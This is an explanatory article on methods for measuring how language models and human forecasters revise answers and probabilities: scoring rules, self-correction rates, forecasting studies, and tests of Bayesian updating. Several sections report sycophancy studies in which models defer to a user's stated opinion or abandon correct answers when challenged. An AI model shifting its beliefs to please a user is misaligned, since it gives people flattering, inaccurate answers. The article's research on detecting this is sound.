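The method can be checked against Zhang's counts for Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions. The model moved between right and wrong on 8.59% of them, and its accuracy fell by 1.13 points. The formulas give 4.86% harmful changes and 3.73% helpful ones, or 159 and 122 questions, matching the published counts. One trap is that software sometimes can't find a "yes" or "no" in a reply. If researchers score unreadable replies as wrong, as Zhang did, these replies become a third option besides "yes" and "no".

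Other combinations of figures pin down less:

- **Change rate and initial accuracy only.** With *f* = 14% and *a* = 80%, the net effect could be anything from −14 to +14 points. At *f* = 30%, only 20% of answers were available to correct, so at least 10% of cases were harmful changes and the range is −30 to +10.
- **More than two options.** The formulas now give maximums, because some changes may have been from one wrong answer to another. With *f* = 14% and *D* = −2 points, harmful changes could be anywhere from 2% to 8% of cases and helpful ones from 0% to 6%.
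- **Accuracy before and after only.** *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* reports that GPT-4 fell from 191 right out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its answers. Reitich worked out that it must have abandoned between 8 and 17 right answers and corrected between 0 and 9 wrong ones. That puts the loss rate between 4% and 9%, but the correction rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.
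- **Both rates but no initial accuracy.** *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested a checking method called Chain-of-Verification on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reports that it corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones. The paper presents this as effective correction with little damage. By the break-even condition, the method helps only if the model starts below about 84%. From 95%, the same rates would cost it 5 points.
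- **Initially right cases only.** Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 computer programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them working alone and 100 when it also saw material from another model. The extra material clearly made it more destructive, but the experiment can't show what it would have done for programs that were failing.

Knowing how a procedure works sometimes lets us count corrections from the scores alone. In another version of the GPT-4 test, the researchers used the answer key to stop the model from revising right answers, and its score rose from 191 to 195. Because no right answer could become wrong, Reitich concludes that the model made exactly four corrections.

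### Shares of what?

Papers use different names for the same two kinds of change and different denominators for their rates. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) defines "recovery rate" as a share of all questions, while Zhang's "RecoveryRate" is a share of the questions that were wrong at first. If a model starts at 80% accuracy and corrects 6 of the 20 wrong answers in every 100, its recovery rate is 6% by the first definition and 30% by the second.

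| Source | Harmful changes | Helpful changes | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 1 − Confidence Level | Critique Score | Initially right or wrong cases |
| Zhang | HarmRate | RecoveryRate | Initially right or wrong cases |
| Reitich | Corruption rate (γ) | Correction rate (c) | Initially right or wrong cases |
| *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* | Misjudgment Rate | Correction Rate | Initially right or wrong cases |
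| *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* | C2W | W2C | All cases |
| *Refining Over Resampling* | Regression rate | Recovery rate | All cases |

Reitich's *c* stands for corrections, the opposite of its meaning in the formulas above.

The choice of denominator matters most when a model's initial accuracy is very high or very low. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed right answers to wrong ones in 8.5% of all cases on a very difficult multiple-choice exam. Only 11% of its initial answers were right, so it abandoned 77% of its right answers. Its accuracy still rose by 2.5 points, because it also changed wrong answers to right ones in 11% of all cases. With initial accuracy so low, many of the right answers it abandoned may have been lucky guesses, in which case the 77% is weak evidence that it discards things it knows.

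### Large changes behind a small net figure

In Yang and colleagues' 2024 tests on BoolQ, Llama3-70B's accuracy went from 76.3% to 76.4%, and Deepseek-7B's from 57.8% to 57.6%. But the models' Confidence Levels and Critique Scores imply that Llama changed about 23% of its answers, half for the better and half for the worse, while Deepseek changed about 1%.

If a developer has to apply the procedure to every answer, and both kinds of error are equally bad, the net change in accuracy is what matters. The separate counts of helpful and harmful changes matter when the developer can choose which answers to revise. Zhang tried using signs of uncertainty in a model's first answer to decide whether to ask for a revision. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when every answer was revised, but rose from 80.8% to 86.0% with selective revision. Zhang treats these selection results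 as exploratory, but no selection rule could have produced that gain if the model had made no helpful changes.

Opposing changes also make a net effect harder to establish. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* uses McNemar's test, which ignores the answers that stayed right or stayed wrong and checks whether the rest split between helpful and harmful more unevenly than chance would explain. The easier set had 8 harmful changes and 6 helpful ones. Fourteen tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven 79% of the time, so the results from 100 questions can't show that the challenge did any harm. At the same rates, a 2-point fall would need about 1,450 questions to pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If 2% of answers changed and every change was harmful, about 300 would be enough.

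## Scoring changes in degree of confidence

A yes-or-no answer can hide a large change in confidence, as the forced-choice tests showed. It also gives a change from 45% to 55% the same weight as one from 5% to 95%. The table scores four changes in a model's confidence in a true claim. It uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 because the claim is true, and lower scores are better.

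| Stated probability | Yes-or-no record | Score before | Score after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% to 55% | Helpful change | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 5% to 95% | Helpful change | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 55% to 99% | No change | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 95% to 55% | No change | 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

The yes-or-no record does not count the rise from 55% to 99%, although that rise improves the score twice as much as the rise from 45% to 55%.

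### Why honest reports score best

A scoring rule is proper if people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report gives them a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that such rules encourage forecasters to be careful and honest.

The Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose someone believes a claim has probability *r* of being true and states probability *x*. The score they should expect is:

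r(1 − x)² + (1 − r)x² = (x − r)² + r(1 − r)

Only the first term on the right depends on *x*, and it is smallest when *x* equals *r*. Someone who believes there is a 70% chance of rain expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70%, and about 0.27 if they say 95%.

Other natural-looking scores fail this test. If the researcher used the unsquared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, the same person would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. A debate study that used this score would reward judges for exaggerating whatever the debate had persuaded them of. Most language models in these studies aren't trying to earn a good score, but the researcher still needs a proper rule, because an improper one can rank a model that exaggerates above one whose probabilities match the frequencies.

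The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is also strictly proper. The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. If a claim is false, someone who gave it 95% gets a Brier score of 0.90 and a logarithmic score of 3.0. At 99.9%, the Brier score rises only to 1.00, while the logarithmic score rises to 6.9. At 100%, the logarithmic score is infinite. The logarithmic score therefore suits cases where a confident mistake would be disastrous. It is awkward for models that often give probabilities of 0% or 100%, because a single mistake at either extreme makes the average infinite.

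### When measuring movement is enough

Many studies report how far beliefs moved and leave out whether the Brier score improved. A little algebra shows when the movement can stand in for the improvement. Let *p* be the stated probability before the intervention, *q* the probability after it, and *y* the outcome. The improvement is (p − y)² − (q − y)². Replacing p − y with (q − y) − (q − p) and multiplying out gives:

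improvement = (q − p)² + 2(q − p)(y − q)

The squared movement, (q − p)², can be calculated without knowing the outcome, but the other term depends on it. On average, that term is negative if beliefs tend to overshoot the truth or move the wrong way, and positive if they tend to move the right way but stop short.

That term averages zero if the new belief is calibrated given both the old and new beliefs. This means that 70% of the claims on which a judge moved from 30% to 70% are true, and likewise for every other pair of starting and finishing beliefs. Expected improvement then equals expected squared movement, so measuring movement is enough, even if the starting beliefs aren't calibrated.

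Maria, the picnicker who went from 30% to 95% after reading a reliable forecast of 70%, shows what happens otherwise. Moving to 70% in such cases would improve her Brier score by an average of 0.16 (0.40 squared). The square of her actual movement was 0.42, but the other term averages −0.325, so her expected improvement was only about 0.10.

A judge's new beliefs can be calibrated overall and still be no more accurate than her old ones. Suppose she finishes at 70% on 200 claims and 140 of them are true. On 100 of these claims she started at 50%, and 60 are true. On the other 100 she started at 90%, and 80 are true. Every belief moved 20 points, so the squared movement is 0.04, yet her Brier score is 0.21 both before and after. She overreacted in both groups, since the frequencies supported moving only to 60% in the first and 80% in the second.

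Random variation also violates the condition. If a model's answer shifts by 9 points by chance when someone repeats the question, the squared movement is about 0.008 although the model has learned nothing. A matched control can estimate this amount if researchers compare squared movements, because random rises and falls cancel out in an average of the raw changes.

Checking the condition directly requires outcome data, which a researcher who measures only movement usually lacks. A partial solution is to check it on questions with known answers and rely on movement for the rest. This works only if the model handles both kinds of question in the same way, which is doubtful if the first kind is trivia and the second is policy.

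#### Two judges who move equally far

Suppose two judges each read arguments about 100 claims and move from 50% to 80% confidence in every one. Both start with a Brier score of 0.25 and have a squared movement of 0.09.

| Claims that are true | Score before | Score after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 65 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.34 | −0.09 |

If 80 of a judge's claims are true, the arguments helped by exactly the squared movement. If only 50 are true, they did harm by the same amount.

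The break-even point of 65 percent is halfway between 50 and 80 percent. With the Brier score, the break-even point is always the midpoint, so moving from one probability to another improves the score if the share of true claims is closer to the new probability than to the old one. With the logarithmic score, the break-even point in this example is about 66 percent.

The size of a movement is also not a valid way to rank judges who all move in the right direction. If 80 of the 100 claims are true, a judge who moves from 50% to 60% improves by 0.05, and so does one who moves from 50% to 100%, because both end up 20 points from 80%.

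### A judge who learns without deciding better

So far the Brier score has served as the measure of improvement, but a better Brier score doesn't always mean better decisions. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict a defendant. Both start out believing there is a 30% probability that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if that probability is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but has to report the result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

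The judge always acquits if there is no investigation. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent, and clears the other 40. An incriminating result raises the probability of guilt to exactly 50%, so the judge convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

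Her verdicts are no more accurate than before. When she acquitted everyone, she was right about the 70 innocent defendants. Now she is right about 30 guilty defendants and 40 innocent ones, which is again 70. A count would show a change rate of 60%, with 30 helpful changes and 30 harmful ones.

Her Brier score does improve, from 0.21 to 0.15. The new score is the average of 0.25 for each of the 60 incriminated defendants and 0 for each of the 40 cleared ones. Because the judge reasons perfectly, the improvement of 0.06 equals the average square of her movements, which were 20 points in 60 cases and 30 points in 40.

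She now knows for certain that 40 defendants are innocent, but she would have acquitted them anyway. A judge who convicted at a 25% probability of guilt would have benefited from the investigation, because she would have convicted all 100 defendants without it and would now acquit 40 innocent people. The Brier score gives credit for information that would help at some threshold, even if the decision-maker uses a different one. A researcher who knows which decision an overseer will make, and at what threshold, should therefore score that decision. A proper score is better when the probabilities might be put to many uses.

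The choice can also affect how real models rank. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models that could search dated news before forecasting events. GPT-5.5 gave its highest probability to the right outcome 57.7% of the time, against 56.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.6 Sol had the better Brier score, 0.554 against 0.564. This score adds up the squared gaps between forecast and result for all the possible outcomes, and it runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on a measure based on logarithmic scores. These differences are small, and the models' other results would matter more to someone choosing between them.

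In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had one model try to move another towards an assigned position. They scored the persuader by how far the other model moved, whether or not that position was true.

### Forecasters who change their minds often

Forecasting tournaments collect thousands of stated probabilities, revised over months, on questions that eventually get an answer. Most studies of belief change lack such data. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) used one tournament to test whether accurate people change their minds more or less than others. The tournament ran from 2011 to 2015 with funding from a US intelligence research agency. The study covered 515 volunteers who worked alone and had each revised forecasts on at least ten questions. There were 481 questions, mostly about geopolitics, and the typical one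 stayed open for about three months.

The researchers measured how often each person made a new forecast and how many percentage points each revision moved. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question, including the first, and moved 20 points per revision. To avoid measuring updating habits and accuracy on the same answers, they randomly split each person's questions in half, measured habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this 50 times.

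They then split the forecasters at the median for each habit. They used Brier scores that run from 0 to 2, so the figures here are halved to match the scale used above.

| Updating habit | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small, frequent | 0.146 |
| Large, frequent | 0.187 |
| Small, infrequent | 0.197 |
| Large, infrequent | 0.216 |

Forecasters who made frequent, small revisions were clearly the most accurate. Treating larger revisions as a sign of open-mindedness would therefore have favoured less accurate forecasters. Counting revisions would have worked better, but the count would have had to exclude cases where forecasters re-entered the same number, which was associated with slightly worse accuracy even though it takes effort.

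Atanasov and colleagues tested whether people should make smaller revisions by recalculating everyone's forecasts as if each revision had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller revisions made the final forecasts up to 4% worse, while revisions 20–30% larger made them about 0.3% better. About 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger revisions, and 25% with smaller ones.

Differences in people's first forecasts mostly explain this. Those who made small revisions had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Those who made frequent revisions started no better than anyone else but finished with more accurate forecasts. Squared movement measures, at best, how much someone improved on their first forecast, not how good that forecast was, so a poor forecaster with a lot to correct can move further than a good one and still end up less accurate.

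Part of the study was an experiment in which the tournament's organisers chose at random who received about an hour of training. Trained forecasters were more accurate and made revisions that were 12% smaller. A statistical analysis attributed 29% of the training's benefit to the smaller revisions, with a wide margin of error (9% to 55%). But the size of revisions was not assigned at random, which weakens this evidence. Training that improved people's first forecasts would have reduced both their errors and their need to revise.

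Most of these questions were also about events that develop gradually, and the researchers warn that the pattern may not hold for sport or drug trials, where one result can justify a large change. In a separate group of 175 elite forecasters, who averaged 5.1 forecasts per question, those who made smaller revisions still tended to be more accurate, but the link between how often they revised and how accurate they were was too weak to distinguish from chance.

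### Language models that revise forecasts

Several recent studies have measured both movement and accuracy in language models, and often found that more movement did not mean better accuracy. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave models up to 16 pieces of evidence about a scientific hypothesis and measured how far each model moved towards the right answer from its own starting point. Qwen3, with its reasoning mode turned off, moved the furthest and had the worst Brier score. Because the measure accounts for direction, Qwen3 can't have scored highly on it by moving mostly the wrong way. The measure deliberately ignores the starting belief. It also uses a log-odds scale, on which going from 50% to 91% counts about the same as going from 91% to 99%, although the first move improves the Brier score far more.

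A model can also predict well despite flawed reasoning. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tracked models that paused during their research to write down their current probabilities, and found that forecasts generally improved between the first note and the last. But in 150 research runs by leading models on 30 prediction-market questions, runs with research or reasoning errors predicted the outcome about as often as runs without them. With only 30 questions, the study could have missed a modest difference.

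Revising too little is also a problem. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak et al., 2026) replayed three months of news to models that could revise their forecasts on 330 questions whenever they chose. GLM 5.1 made the fewest revisions and did poorly, even though it was rarely overconfident when wrong. As with the human forecasters, a model could score well either by revising well or by starting with good forecasts, so the researchers also gave every model the weakest model's first forecasts. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro then improved by similar amounts, GLM 5.1 improved less, and Qwen3.6 Plus hardly improved at all. All of them still scored worse than if they had made no predictions, although they received feedback showing that their scores were negative.

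Goel and colleagues conclude that the models were anchored to the bad starting forecasts, and another of their results fits this. When GPT-5.5 revised its forecasts as the news came in, its top answer was right 24.8% of the time, compared with 31.2% when it researched each question from scratch the day before the answer became known. However, the model also worked on one question at a time in the fresh attempts, so some of the difference may come from divided attention.

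The amount of new evidence also matters, since a model with nothing new to read has no reason to change its forecast. *Forecast-Dojo* had models forecast the same events at several dates and estimated how much relevant news had appeared between dates. The Brier score improved by 0.007 on average in the quarter of intervals with the least new evidence, and by 0.071 in the quarter with the most. These models made each forecast from scratch, so the result shows the value of newer information more than any skill at revising. The pattern was similar when models could carry notes forward from earlier forecasts, but the notes improved the overall Brier score for only six of the 12 models.

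In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) showed six small models 1,613 pairings of a question with a news item. They compared each model's change in confidence with the change in the crowd forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, rather than with the outcome. They argue that scoring against the outcome would penalize a model for giving a low probability to an unlikely event that then happened. That is true of any single question, but it is a weak objection to a proper score over many questions, because unlikely events mostly don't happen and the model that gave them honest low probabilities scores better overall. Comparing with the crowd is more useful when there are too few questions for luck to even out, or when the outcomes won't be known for years.

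Yuan and colleagues report that the models moved too little. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), another study of how models revise probabilities, objects that their main results give only the average squared difference between the model's change and the crowd's, which doesn't show whether the model moved too little or too much. The two changes were also measured on different scales. Yuan and colleagues converted the crowd's probabilities with a formula that turns 50% into 0.50 but 100% into only 0.73, while the models' answers could go up to 1. A model that matched the crowd's move from 50% to 100% would therefore appear to have moved more than twice as far.

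## Judging a change when there is no answer key

When an outcome is years away, a researcher can compare a model's revisions with a crowd's, as Yuan and colleagues did. Many questions have no crowd forecast and will never have an agreed answer. For those questions, a researcher can only judge whether the information available at the time warranted the change. Some researchers consider this a poor substitute for scoring changes against outcomes, while others think it is the right standard even when the answer is known.

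### Outcome or warrant

Shapira and colleagues would judge a change by the credibility of the source, the strength of the evidence and the information the model already had. They argue that the model has no access to the answer key, so judging its change by the key would hold it responsible for information it could not have used.

Suppose a model is 60% sure of answer A on a two-option question, and a source that is right 80% of the time picks B. The source is four times as likely to pick B when B is right as when B is wrong, so Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, raises the odds for B from 40:60 to 160:60, a probability of 73%. The model should switch to B, although it will be wrong in about 27 of every 100 such cases. Counting those 27 switches as failures would penalise the model for following good evidence.

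Supporters of outcome scoring can reply that nobody needs to judge the cases one at a time. Over 100 cases, a model that switches gets about 73 right and a model that keeps its answer gets about 27, so accuracy alone rewards the warranted policy. Researchers also don't have to decide how much weight the source's word deserved. This is an advantage because people disagree about the strength of arguments, and a researcher who grades warrant by hand may reward agreement with their own views.

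The reply works only if the test cases are a fair sample. Many sycophancy tests take questions that the model answered correctly and always add a false claim. Every switch is then harmful, however credible the source, so a model that switches when the evidence warrants it no longer scores best on plain accuracy.

Whether to score outcomes or judge warrant therefore depends on the decision. Someone choosing whether to adopt a debate procedure should score outcomes on realistic cases, because they need to know whether the procedure as a whole produces right answers. Someone training a model to weigh claims, or asking whether a particular change was reasonable, should judge whether the change was warranted. Warrant is hard to measure without relying on the researcher's opinion.

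### Comparing a model with an ideal observer

The measurement is easiest when the researcher decides how strong the evidence is. Kumaran and colleagues did this in a 2026 *Nature Machine Intelligence* paper, with their questions about the latitudes of cities. They told Gemma 3 12B that another model had answered the same question, and that this adviser was right 50%, 60% or some higher percentage of the time, up to 100%. The adviser didn't exist, so the researchers could choose its answer and accuracy freely.

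Gemma's initial confidence came from the probabilities it gave to the two options, rescaled to match its real accuracy. Bayes' rule then gave the confidence an ideal observer would have after hearing the advice. Only the rescaling needs an answer key.

With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as the ideal observer's when the adviser disagreed, and 1.10 times as far when the adviser agreed. The next table shows Gemma's final confidence in its first choice minus the ideal confidence, in percentage points, so positive numbers mean Gemma was too confident.

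| Adviser | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no answer | 0 | +21 |
| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees | −30 | +9 |

When Gemma could see its first answer and the adviser disagreed, its final belief was only 9 points from the ideal because two large errors partly cancelled out. Seeing its own answer made it too confident, but it also gave the opposing advice about twice the weight it deserved. A final belief close to the ideal is therefore weak evidence that a model weighed the advice well.

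The clearest unwarranted changes came from uninformative advice. On a two-option question, an adviser who is right half the time provides no information, and Gemma's prompt stated that 50% was chance level. When such an adviser disagreed and the first answer was hidden, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. Those switches were unjustified even when they led to the right answer.

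This ideal observer assumes that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to Gemma's, but according to the prompt, both had trained on the same dataset. If they tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula assumes. The numbers may also be out of date. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 published findings on 20 models and classified 22 as expired, including the finding that models abandon correct answers when challenged.

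### Testing a model against its own probabilities

Real evidence seldom comes with a stated accuracy, so Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, have the model estimate how strong the evidence is. They prompt it for how likely a claim is, and how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. From these estimates they calculate the probability the model should give the claim after seeing the evidence, and compare that with the probability it states.

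For example, a model might say that a negotiation has a 40% chance of ending in agreement. It also says that a friendly remark is 60% likely if agreement is coming and 20% likely if it isn't. Its belief after the friendly remark should be:

0.40 × 0.60 / (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.24/0.36 = 67%

If the model outputs 80%, its answer is 13 points away from what its own numbers imply. The method doesn't require knowing how the negotiation ended, so it also works for the moral and cultural judgments that Atwell and colleagues included.

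To test for sycophancy, they asked for the final belief in three ways: with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third person predicting the outcome, and with the user predicting it. The third person controls for the possibility that anyone's opinion carries some information. Llama 3.2 3B hardly responded to the third person but moved a long way towards the user's prediction. GPT-4o mini moved 0.40 towards the user's prediction on a log-odds scale, but it also moved 0.32 when the third person made the same prediction. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the full 0.40 would have counted as deference to the user.

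Sycophancy sometimes made the models more coherent by accident. If the model in the example had moved only to 50%, and the user's opinion had then pushed it to 60%, its error would have fallen from 17 points to 7, even though the opinion added no new facts about the negotiation. Atwell and colleagues therefore separated the cases where a model had moved too far from those where it had not moved far enough. For GPT-4o mini, the user's opinion raised the typical error by about 10 points when the model had moved too far and lowered it by about 10 when it had not moved far enough. These effects nearly cancelled in the average over all cases, which changed by only about 1 point.

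Half of that pattern follows from arithmetic. The first group contains only cases where the belief was already too high and the user's opinion pushed it higher, so the error had to grow. The drop in error in the second group was not guaranteed, because a large enough push would have overshot.

A more serious weakness of the standard is that Atwell and colleagues calculate the ideal belief from the evidence alone, even when the prompt also contains an opinion. The method can therefore never count a belief change caused by the opinion as justified. But they also argue that an opinion can be evidence. The opinion of a user who was at the negotiation, for example, might deserve more weight than a stranger's.

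A training experiment shows why it helps to report the influence of both the user and the third person. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most coherent answers. The total influence of the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.78, while its extra influence over the third person's fell from 1.16 to 0.12. Most of the second drop came from the model starting to follow the third person as well, so the second figure alone would make sycophancy look nearly eliminated.

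### How far beliefs should move

Sometimes a researcher has only a record of someone's probabilities over time and doesn't know what evidence they were based on. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) proved in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that this record alone can show whether the person is updating rationally.

Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a belief. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current belief, so it is 0.25 at a belief of 50% and zero at complete certainty. It is also the Brier score that a person holding belief *p* should expect. The theorem is that expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty for a Bayesian, meaning someone who always revises by Bayes' rule from a correct understanding of how the evidence arises.

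The proof rests on one fact. A Bayesian can't expect her next belief to be higher than her current one, because if she did, she would already have raised it. So if *p* is her belief now and *q* is her next belief, the average of *q* is *p*, and:

average of (q − p)² = average of q² − p² = p(1 − p) − average of q(1 − q)

The left side is expected movement and the right side is the expected fall in uncertainty. Adding up the steps gives the result for a whole record.

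In Augenblick and Rabin's example, someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and tracks the probability that both will be heads. The probability starts at 25%.

| Tosses | Belief | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four sequences are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16. Uncertainty starts at 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 and ends at zero, so it also falls by 3/16. Someone who overreacted to a first head by jumping to 70% would average about 0.28 in movement, while uncertainty would still fall by 3/16, or about 0.19.

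Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved about 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People who moved a lot on one event tended to do so on others, so the excess seems to be partly a personal habit. In a large sports betting market, price movement nearly matched the fall in uncertainty once Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

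This is compatible with Atanasov and colleagues' finding, from the same tournament, that slightly larger revisions would have improved most people's final forecasts. Movement includes steps that later steps undo, so someone who goes from 60% to 70% and back has a total movement of 0.02 but no net reduction in uncertainty. Forecasters could waver too much from week to week and still end up too close to where they started.

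They could also overreact to some news and underreact to the rest. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people single clues of known reliability about a question with two equally likely answers. People revised their beliefs too much when a clue was less than 60% reliable, treating the weakest clues as about twice as strong as they were, and too little when it was more than two-thirds reliable. An average excess of 20% could combine both errors, so telling someone to make smaller revisions might worsen their response to important news.

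The theorem is about averages, so a single record rarely proves anything. For a person who starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that total movement above 2.07 is enough to reject rational updating with 95% confidence, and their simulations suggest that about 1.31 would be enough. Even the lower figure takes about eight swings between 30% and 70%. A single record can never show that someone's beliefs moved too little to be rational.

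The test also misses some irrational belief changes, which is a problem for many alignment experiments. Someone who always moves from 50% to 75% is clearly irrational, because she could predict the change and make it in advance. But her movement is 0.25² = 0.0625, and her uncertainty also falls by 0.0625, from 0.25 to 0.1875. The two quantities are equal for any single move from 50%. So if a study starts every judge at 50% and measures their beliefs only once more, after a debate, every judge will pass the test, however the debate affected them.

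### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test the same property in another way. A martingale is a sequence in which the expected next value equals the current one, as a Bayesian's beliefs do. They fit a straight line that predicts each change from the belief before it:

change in belief = slope × prior belief + constant

The score is the slope, which should be zero for a Bayesian because her current belief doesn't predict the direction of her next change. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. With a slope of 0.10, a claim that starts at 80% gains 6 points relative to one that starts at 20%.

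They tested six models on forecasting questions, on contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a machine learning conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. They told each model to think critically, told it to stick to its prior view, or gave it no special instruction. GPT-4o read the reasoning and assigned a probability to the belief expressed at each step.

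When models reasoned alone, step by step ("chain of thought"), the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instruction and subject. It averaged 0.10 on r/ChangeMyView, 0.09 on paper review and 0.04 on forecasting. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none was reliably different from zero. Debate may reduce entrenchment on such questions, but the estimates for debate were less precise.

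A positive slope can appear even when reasoning improved the beliefs, if the initial beliefs were too close to 50%. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60% to 100 claims, of which 80 are true, and 40% to another 100, of which 20 are true. After reasoning, it assigns the two groups 80% and 20%. The slope is strongly positive because the high beliefs rose and the low ones fell, but the Brier score improved from 0.20 to 0.16.

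He and colleagues therefore checked the score against outcomes. In forecasting, combinations of models and prompts with slopes further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. For models reasoning alone, a slope of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%, and a slope of 0.04 to a score slightly worse than 0.25. This suggests that timid first answers were not the main cause of the positive slopes. But the result is a correlation, so it doesn't show that entrenchment caused the errors.

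They found no such link in paper review. They attribute this to acceptance decisions being a noisy standard of quality, which is plausible, but the score may also work less well there. The three negative slopes among the 54 all came from paper review, and from models instructed to stick to their prior view, which should have pushed the slope up. So the evidence that the score tracks accuracy comes from forecasting, but the method is most needed for questions like those on r/ChangeMyView, where nobody can check whether it does.

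### Noise that looks like overreaction

All of these tests assume that the recorded probabilities are the model's beliefs. Random errors in the readings add to movement, and the added movement grows with the number of changes. If the typical error is 5 percentage points, the errors add about 0.10 over 20 changes. A Bayesian who starts at 50% should expect a total movement of only 0.25 on the way to complete certainty.

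Random error also lowers the Martingale Score. A reading that is too high by chance will probably be followed by a lower one, so high readings seem to predict falls. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated a perfect Bayesian and added noise to its stated beliefs. Its slope was −0.035 instead of zero, and it also showed excess movement, so both tests classed a rational agent as overreacting.

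Each change is measured from one reading to the next, and error in the starting reading biases the slope. Akke and colleagues remove this bias by using the reading before the starting one to help estimate the relationship, because that earlier reading's error does not affect the change. For movement, they estimate the noise from how often one change reverses the previous one, then subtract it. After these corrections, the simulated agent scored close to zero on both tests.

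They then applied both tests to five language models that chose chemistry and biology experiments in rounds and saw the results. Both tests showed overreaction, even with the corrections. He and colleagues had found entrenchment, but in models reasoning without new evidence. The two findings are compatible if models become entrenched when they reason without new data and overreact when they receive it.

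Noise pushes the slope down, so it can't easily explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found. Their scores may understate how entrenched the models were. The negative slopes in the forecasting debates are less secure, because noise alone could have produced them.

The corrections work only if the errors in successive readings are unrelated. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. Its probabilities drifted in a consistent direction over roughly the first five answers and then settled. A researcher who takes only two or three readings would record the drift as a change of belief. Neither correction would remove it, but a matched control would reveal it. Kumaran concludes that a model's reported confidence follows its commitment to an answer more than the answer's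 correctness. This raises a further doubt, because Bayes' rule applies to probabilities, not degrees of commitment.

Augenblick and Rabin suggest that it may be better to treat very large random errors as a flaw to detect than as a nuisance to remove. For language models, the choice depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Someone assessing a model's advice should keep the random error, because a user who asks once gets it along with the model's belief, but someone testing whether the model overreacts to arguments should remove it.

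### Coherent but wrong

A person can pass the movement test and the Martingale test while learning nothing. Suppose she starts at 50% on every claim and tosses a coin repeatedly, moving up 10 points for heads and down 10 for tails until she reaches 0% or 100%. Her expected next belief always equals her current one, and her expected movement is exactly 0.25, as the theorem requires. If half the claims are true, she ends up certain about every claim and wrong half the time, and her Brier score worsens from 0.25 to 0.50. Atwell and colleagues' method would detect this, provided she admits that the coin is equally likely to land heads whether a claim is true or false.

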